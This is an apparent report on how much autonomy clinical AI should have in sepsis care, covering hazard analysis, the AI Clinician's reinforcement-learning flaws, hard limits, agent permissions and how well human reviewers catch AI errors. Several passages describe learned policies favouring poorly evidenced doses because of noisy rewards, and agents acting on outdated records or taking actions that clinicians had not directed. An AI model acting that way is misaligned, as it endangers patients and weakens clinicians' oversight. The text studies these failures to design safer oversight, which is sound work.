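Software moves from A1 to A2 when it begins to prepare actions that the hospital's systems can execute. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the alert still has to choose a drug and write the order, whereas at A2 the software has already prepared the order and the doctor can send it with one click. Liu and Liu require that click to be an explicit and informed authorisation for that patient.

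At A3, unlike A2, the software executes actions without anyone authorising the case at the time, so everything from A3 upwards is autonomous action. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. A draft Utah law makes a similar distinction, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

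Liu and Liu's scale is new, and they say independent researchers still need to check whether different assessors would assign the same level. A level also doesn't show how dangerous an action is, since software that releases a repeat blood test and software that releases a drug are both at A3. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* makes this point about research sites and recommends judging a tool by its autonomy and its impact together.

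### A hazard analysis, step by step

A hazard analysis is a way to judge that impact before launch. Clinicians and engineers answer the same five questions about each action:

1. What can go wrong? The software may act when it shouldn't, fail to act when it should, or act with the wrong dose, on the wrong patient or at the wrong time. The team lists possible causes, such as a wrong score, a late laboratory result or an order sent twice.
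2. How severe is the harm? The team considers the worst credible outcome as well as the usual one. An unneeded antibiotic does little harm to most patients but can kill someone who is allergic to it.
3. Can staff reverse it? They can cancel an order until a nurse gives the drug. After that, they can only treat the effects.
4. How long do staff have to intervene? A cancel button gives no protection if the drug reaches the patient before anyone looks at the screen.
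5. How many patients will the fault affect before anyone notices? This is roughly the number of harmful actions per day multiplied by the number of days until discovery.

Suppose the hospital with 144 alerts per 1,000 patients admits 1,000 patients every ten days. After an update, its sepsis software can no longer load allergy lists and treats an empty list as "no allergies". One in 12 of the flagged patients is allergic to the standard antibiotic, and staff take ten days to find the fault. The table compares three uses of the software.

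| | Shows a score (A0) | Prepares an order (A2) | Releases the order (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | A wrong score misleads the doctor | The doctor signs an unsafe order | A nurse gives a drug on an unsafe order |
| Worst credible harm | Late treatment of sepsis | A fatal allergic reaction | A fatal allergic reaction |
| Reversibility | The doctor can reassess the patient | The doctor can reject the order | Staff can cancel only until the dose |
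| Time to intervene | Often hours | Until the doctor signs, then until the dose | Minutes between release and dose |
| Allergic patients with an unsafe order after ten days | None from this fault | 3, if doctors reject nine of the 12 orders | 12 |

Doctors who see only a score write their own orders, so a failed allergy check in the system doesn't affect them. At A2, the result depends on how many unsafe orders the doctors catch. At A3, the hospital relies on a nurse or pharmacist to notice an unsafe order in time, although neither may know that the check has failed.

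The team must also count the harm of waiting. Releasing the order without approval would get antibiotics sooner to the 24 flagged patients who do have sepsis, which matters if a doctor takes 50 minutes to respond at night. It would not help the 16 patients the model misses. The hospital could also shorten the delay by paging a second doctor after ten minutes, while keeping the doctor's assessment.

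*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that good performance is necessary but not sufficient for giving a system authority to act. It would also limit that authority by how well staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and contain the consequences. The paper is about AI that controls physical equipment, but the argument applies equally well to drugs. Staff would struggle to do most of these things if the system released antibiotics in error, so the hospital in the example should stop at A2.

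### The AI Clinician and rare doses

A sepsis score leaves the choice of treatment to a doctor, but some learned systems recommend treatments. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example for sepsis, the AI Clinician. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which sequence of actions earns the most reward. The researchers could not let it experiment on patients, so they trained it on past patients' records.

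The researchers used 17,083 intensive-care admissions and trained the model on 80% of them. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. In each state the model chose among 25 treatments, which combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

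They then estimated how the learned policy would have performed on 79,073 admissions at other hospitals. It scored 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians.

Learning from records can make rare treatments look better than they are. Suppose 40% of patients in a very severe state survive whatever dose they get, and the model scores survival as +100 and death as −100. The usual dose, which hundreds of patients received, then has an average reward of about −20. Six patients received an unusual dose and four survived, so its average is +33. A model that picks the highest average will recommend the unusual dose, even though it works no better. Four or more of six patients would survive by chance about 18% of the time. With five such rare doses, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 63%.

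In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) saw this kind of error in their learned sepsis policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had little evidence against minimal treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a similar criticism from 2019, that Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients because its estimates for rare actions are high but noisy.

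The AI Clinician's developers had tried to prevent this. They limited the model to treatments that clinicians had chosen fairly often and discarded any transition between states that occurred fewer than five times. Their 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues), reports that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, at most 5% had received it, so the limit excluded only the rarest treatments.

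### Judging a treatment policy from old records

The score of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform using patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

Patient's weight = product, over all decisions, of (probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment ÷ probability that clinicians choose it)

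If the new policy always picks a single treatment in each state, one disagreement with the clinician's choice makes a patient's weight zero. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps against 13 for the whole group.

This can make a bad policy look good. With one version of the method, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, because the evaluation counted only patients who had needed neither. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoided off-policy evaluation for a similar reason. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so evaluating a policy that does would leave out most of the recorded deaths.

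Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that their policy would choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 the rest of the time, so no patient had a weight of exactly zero. But if the 24 share that 1% equally, each has a probability of about 0.04%. A single disagreement therefore still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, other things being equal.

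The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the model's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so doses far above almost any recommendation are associated with higher mortality. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues noted another weakness. The comparison averaged each patient's differences over time, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

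In their 2019 reply to criticisms by Russell Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that Jeter's group had tested its own model on a much smaller set of patients. They also rejected the comparison with a no-treatment policy, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. However, they acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the AI Clinician might have learned some incorrect decisions. They said it was "nowhere near ready" to set patients' doses directly and needed prospective trials.

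### Penalties and hard limits

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) carried out a hazard analysis of the AI Clinician. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four dangerous situations, then counted how often clinicians had made the unsafe choice in each. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

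| Situation | Unsafe choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less and venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure of at least 75, venous pressure of at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

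Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices by these definitions, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. The model did significantly better in three of the four situations. Some of the clinicians' unsafe choices were probably deliberate. For example, a doctor may keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, and some patients with untreated low blood pressure were near the end of life.

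The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the model's reward for each unsafe choice and retrained it. The retrained model recommended 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians had made. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, still far above the clinicians', but those estimates come from the same kind of off-policy evaluation.

A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend an unsafe treatment but does not forbid it, so thousands of unsafe recommendations remained. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* explains that one hazard in the original system was its lack of hard-coded rules to stop obviously dangerous decisions. With such a rule, called a hard limit, the model ranks its 25 treatments, and separate software deletes every treatment that breaks the rule and selects the highest-ranked one left. If none is left, the software refers the patient to a doctor.

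The limit can depend on past practice. For example, *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a model that cannot recommend vasopressors in a state where no clinician ever gave them. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying with treatments for which there are enough data. Such a limit would prevent the rare-dose error but not an error that clinicians make often. Clinicians left very low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time, so a rule that allowed common choices would allow that too.

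A clinical limit, such as a ban on the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high, applies no matter how often doctors have broken it. It can also restrict how fast a dose changes. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) found that learned sepsis policies could recommend vasopressor doses that were too high or changed too suddenly. Numerical limits are hard to choose. Festor and colleagues note that doctors have no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure. They also note that their four situations don't cover other dangers, such as rapid infusions of fluid in patients with heart failure.

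Hard limits also depend on the record being correct. The electronic record cannot capture the water that patients lose through their skin and breath. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that a model may therefore recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

### Agents that prepare orders

Language models have made it much easier to build software that prepares orders. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Dinc and Ardic describe agents as systems that plan a series of steps, use other software to carry them out and adjust the plan based on the results. An agent asked to optimise a patient's anticoagulation could retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. Dinc and Ardic say that many medical agents are limited to predefined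 types of action and need human approval for high-impact actions.

The more steps a workflow has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If an agent gets each of eight steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 85% of the time. A doctor who sees only the final order may not notice that the agent looked up the wrong kidney result at step two. The hospital should therefore assign a level of autonomy to each step. Reading the record might not need approval, while messaging the patient or ordering a drug would need it.

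An agent may also act on outdated information, a hazard described in the online handbook chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. For example, it may read the record at 10:00 and finish an order at 10:20, after a new blood result has made the order unsafe. The ordering system should recheck the allergies, recent results and current medicines just before the order goes out. The chapter also treats it as a safety event when clinicians discover that an agent did something they hadn't directed, even if the action was correct, because they can't supervise actions they don't know are possible.

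A written instruction not to release orders acts like a penalty, in that it only makes a language model less likely to release them. Giving the agent an account that cannot release orders sets a hard limit on what it can do through that account. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends explicit permissions, a list of approved tools, a log of every action, and human oversight before irreversible steps rather than a nominal review at the end.

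Researchers are also using language models to choose sepsis treatment. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) warns that choosing treatments for their estimated value still pushes a system towards treatments that can't be verified from the records. The paper's own system balances estimated value against past practice for each choice, and writes its rationale afterwards so that the rationale can't influence the choice. A doctor reviewing the choice should therefore not read a persuasive rationale as an account of how the system made it.

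### What a written permission contains

Liu and Liu recommend recording a system's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", much as a hospital records which procedures a nurse may perform. They would pair it with a safety case, which sets out the evidence for that level of authority. An entry for the invented sepsis system might look like this:

| Part of the permission | Example |
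|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Show the score. Prepare, but do not release, an order for the first dose of one named antibiotic. Release an order for a blood lactate test, at most once every six hours. |
| Patients and settings | Adults on two surgical wards, using a stated model version and a threshold of 25 |
| Excluded cases | Pregnant patients, patients with an allergy to the antibiotic or severe kidney disease, and anyone who has already had antibiotics for this infection |
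| Missing or old inputs | If the allergy list fails to load or the last vital signs are over four hours old, prepare no order and page the nurse in charge |
| Conditions that lower authority | After a new model version, a change of laboratory equipment, a serious injury or a month with a positive predictive value below 20%, show the score only |

The permission must be specific enough for software to enforce. An ordering system can block an action when a kidney-function result crosses a stated limit, but it cannot enforce "use with caution in kidney disease", which leaves the decision to whoever is on duty. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends deciding in advance which actions an agent may execute automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which it must escalate.

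Software can easily treat missing data as reassuring. An empty allergy list may mean that the patient has no allergies, that nobody asked or that the connection failed. The software should act only on an explicit entry such as "no known allergies". The ward also needs a warning when the software fails, because a screen without alerts looks the same whether patients are stable or the score has stopped updating. Staff then need a fallback they can use immediately, such as the NEWS2 score.

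The system's authority to act without approval should drop automatically when a problem appears, and only a named committee should be able to restore it. Otherwise a busy department may leave a faulty system running while people debate whether the problem is serious enough to justify restricting it. Staff also need enough practice working without the system, or they may be reluctant to switch it off.

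### The case for staying at an advisory level

Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. The evidence on sepsis treatment supports that caution. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* considers decision support appropriate now but unsupervised use in need of stronger evidence, because most studies of AI for fluid treatment are retrospective. Between one in eight and one in four alerts from version 2 of the Epic model have been correct, depending on the health system. That accuracy may be enough to justify sending a doctor to the bedside, but it is a weak basis for giving a drug.

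Automatic release may also save less time than it seems. If a doctor must examine the patient anyway, a prepared order already saves most of the typing, so automatic release saves only the signature. If the doctor no longer examines the patient, it saves much more time, but the hospital loses the check that separated true alerts from false ones. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, favours agents that prepare low-risk work for clinicians to review, with deliberate friction before high-risk steps.

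The main argument for letting the system act without approval is that clinicians also make mistakes and are sometimes slow to respond. Festor and colleagues counted more unsafe choices by clinicians than by the AI Clinician. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues for letting AI act alone on some cases and support clinicians on the rest. A hospital can apply the same idea to actions. The sepsis software could order a lactate test by itself, because an unnecessary test does little harm and the result helps the doctor, but a doctor would still have to sign the antibiotic order.

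## How often reviewing clinicians catch the system's errors

Having a doctor sign a prepared antibiotic order protects the patient only if the doctor notices when the order is wrong. Reviewers' performance can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that they detect and correct, and the wrong-override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that they replace with incorrect ones. Most evidence on the catch rate comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many clinicians follow them.

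### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a preprint later published in NEJM AI, reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

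Three physicians scored each participant's reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

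Those averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians who received a planted error still chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time. Some of them may never have opened the recommendation, so the catch rate may be lower than 62%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this literature, Sánchez (2026) points out that every participant had taken the training. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

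An earlier experiment found much lower catch rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was a real new product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

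| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the system's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time.

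Results in other tasks vary widely. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, describes a case in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes by nearly nine-tenths, from 63.6% to 7.8%.

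Differences in how hard the output is to check probably explain part of this range. Someone who knows what the doctor said can check a note against it sentence by sentence, while a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has to judge the whole image again. Sánchez similarly argues that checking a language model's diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as reaching one independently.

### Errors that leave nothing to check

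A system can also err by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was normal.

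Omissions are also the most common error in clinical notes drafted by AI. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. In the experiment with drafted messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught false statements. The automated reviewers that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at finding omissions than false statements, so a hospital can't assume that a second AI system will catch what doctors miss.

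### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

A clinician may agree with a wrong output without having been influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, with 13 family physicians in Spain and 260 simulated consultations. The AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only some.

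When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 38.8% of those who could not see it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and many misled the physicians and the software in the same way. The 17-point difference could reflect automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped physicians, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the paper's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

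Physicians can also trust advice from people too much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

Review works best when the reviewer and the system make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which humans and AI made different errors, so humans could often compensate when the AI failed. That research also used written vignettes, and the overlap in errors may differ for other tasks.

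### How far the experiments apply to practice

Errors are far more common in experiments that plant them than in most clinical systems. Half of the vignettes in one group of Qazi's trial contained an error, as did 30% of the test images in Dratsch's experiment. Physicians who keep seeing errors have good reason to become suspicious, so they could catch a smaller share of errors in practice.

Other differences could make practice safer. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, and may take more care because a mistake would hurt someone. Staff also have more chances to notice a wrong diagnosis as treatment continues. Sánchez concludes that Dratsch's experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that it does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

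The same caution applies to every catch rate in this section. These studies show that trained, experienced clinicians can miss many errors, but a hospital has to measure the catch rate for its own system and staff.

### Ability and willingness to object

Two reviewers can have the same catch rate for different reasons. One may be unable to tell right outputs from wrong ones, while the other notices that something is odd but doesn't object. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, separates these causes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI output, with two formulas:

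Ability = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-override rate)

Criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrong-override rate)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An ability of 0 means the reviewer objects to right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A higher criterion means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before objecting.

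The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave the correct rating for 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and an incorrect rating for 20.3% of the right ones. If these are their catch rate and wrong-override rate, their ability to tell wrong suggestions from right ones was about 0. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the very experienced group. This method probably understates everyone's ability, because it counts a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong rating as having missed the error.

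The nurses, by contrast, had some ability to tell incorrect recommendations from correct ones but often didn't act on it. On average, they reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations, yet they still accepted half of them.

How readily a reviewer should object depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake matters. The best point is where the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely the evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is right, reaches:

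Best threshold = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (stakes when the output is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

If 2% of outputs are wrong, and missing an error does as much harm as overriding a correct output, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 49 times (98 ÷ 2) as likely to accompany a wrong output as a right one. If missing an error does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 4.9.

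### Rare errors and busy reviewers

The formula implies that reviewers should object less often to a good system than to a bad one. But people can also check less carefully when errors are rare. A doctor who reviews 30 outputs a day will see an error about every other day if the error rate is 2%. If the rate is 0.2%, the doctor will see one about every 17 working days, and every careful check before then will confirm the system's output.

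Psychologists have studied this problem outside medicine. One result is the title of a paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites it along with research by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh on "complacency" among people who monitor automated systems. An experiment that plants errors in a third or half of the cases can't measure how far attention falls when errors are rare.

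Time pressure and the effort of objecting also matter. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to reassure the patient, document the decision and justify not doing a biopsy. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary treatment, but the extra work of overriding it may make doctors less willing to object even when their judgement is good.

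Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, summarises an argument that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made in *The Lancet* in June 2026. They argue that human review of medical AI is often symbolic, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints turn it into quick approval. They also argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, and that a single reviewer will miss harms to patients who belong to several disadvantaged groups. In many poorer countries, they add, clinicians have so many patients that oversight that depends on their constant availability is unrealistic and could increase risk.

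The planted-error experiments partly support this argument, since physicians with time and training still missed errors. However, the *Lancet* article is a viewpoint and doesn't measure how often review is symbolic. Review greatly reduced errors in speech-recognition notes, which shows that it can work when the output is easy to check. More careful reviewers wouldn't be enough to detect the harms to disadvantaged groups, so those harms call for programme-level oversight.

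### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult vignettes with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use conventional resources. The median scores, 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, did not differ significantly. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it without the physicians.

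The physicians therefore gained little from a model that performed much better than they did. They may have written poor prompts, stayed with their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial didn't test these explanations. The model it used is now old, and newer models and interfaces could produce a different result.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, looked directly at what happens when people and AI disagree. They combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others covered tasks such as detecting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. For every 1,000 cases, their averages imply roughly the following:

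| | AI right, person initially wrong | AI wrong, person initially right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 | 130 |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | 71 | 26 |
| Person kept the first answer | 139 | 104 |

People kept their correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI gave wrong advice, but they also kept their wrong answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was right. By the formula above, their ability to distinguish right from wrong advice was only about 0.4. Ignoring good advice reduced their accuracy far more than following bad advice did, because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them.

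These participants formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer, while Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion with the image. That may be one reason the two studies found opposite tendencies. Profession and task may also matter. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* contrasts its nurses with 223 dermatologists in another study, who relied mainly on their own judgement.

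### Comparing the team with the system

Many studies compare clinicians working with and without AI, and clinicians often do better with it. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. This result supports using the AI, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's own output, because the trial had no group whose scans were read by the AI alone.

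The relevant test of oversight is how the system performs with a reviewer compared with how it performs without one. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, working together improved results when the humans were better than the model, but adding a human tended to make results worse when the model was better.

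*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) challenges the pessimistic reading of that result. It re-analyses all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and argues that most experiments gave too little attention to how people learn to work with AI. Someone who never finds out which outputs were wrong has little chance to learn when to object. A clinician who works with the same system for a year may do better, if the hospital provides that feedback.

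According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes the same review somewhat more positively, reporting that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

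Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from human-AI collaboration but usually measured short-term task performance, so the effect of clinicians' review on patients' health is much less clear.

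In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found some evidence that experts gain less from AI than non-experts do. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, tend to distrust algorithmic advice the most. A hospital that assigns senior doctors to review may therefore catch more errors but also have more correct advice overridden.

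### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a difference in patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the drop.

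A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
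| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

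The Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, and others may have improved simply through practice. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years, but there too the software's effect is hard to separate from that of experience.

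The Polish situation is closer to ordinary oversight because reviewers work with the system every day. If their unaided skill falls, they may catch fewer errors and do worse when the system is unavailable.

### When review prevents more errors than it causes

The catch rate alone can't show whether review helps, because reviewers can also introduce an error whenever the system is right. In an invented example, a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs.

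Without review, there are 200 errors. Reviewing clinicians correct 120 of those and miss 80, but they also change 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs to incorrect ones. That leaves 80 + 98 = 178 errors, 22 fewer than without review.

If the developers then improve the system so that only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the reviewers' two rates stay the same, there are 100 errors without review. With review, clinicians miss 40 of those errors and add 99 new ones, for a total of 139, so review now increases the number of errors by 39 instead of reducing it.

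| System's error rate | Errors without review | System errors missed | Errors added by reviewers | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 139 |

For the general rule, let N be the number of cases, e the system's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate. There are N × e errors without review. With review, the number is:

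Errors with review = N × e × (1 − c) + N × (1 − e) × w

The first term counts the system errors that reviewers miss and the second counts the errors they add. Review reduces the total if this sum is less than N × e. Dividing both sides by N and rearranging gives the condition:

c·e > w·(1 − e)

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This happens when the system's error rate is above the break-even rate, w ÷ (c + w), which in the example is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. Below that rate, review increases errors.

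Applying the rule to the rates from Dratsch's experiment gives a break-even point of about 28% for the very experienced radiologists and 51% for the inexperienced ones. The calculation treats every change of category as equally serious, but a small disagreement about a BI-RADS rating may not affect the patient's care.

A hospital also can't assume that c and w will stay fixed. If a better system makes errors rarer, reviewers may become less attentive and catch fewer of them, but they may also trust the system more and make fewer wrong overrides. Signal detection theory recommends that reviewers demand stronger evidence before objecting when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers with the same ability who did this would catch only about 31% of errors but would wrongly override only about 0.1% of correct outputs, for a total of about 79 errors, compared with 100 without review.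 When c and w stay fixed, review does harm in this example because the reviewers object too readily for a system that is almost always right.

Reviewing 10,000 cases at one minute each takes 167 hours. With a 2% error rate, that is more than seven hours of review for each error avoided.

### Why severity can reverse the result

Counting errors treats a typing mistake and a fatal dose as equal. To correct this, let S be the average harm that reviewers prevent when they catch an error and O the average harm they cause with a wrong override. Review reduces harm if:

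c·e·S > w·(1 − e)·O

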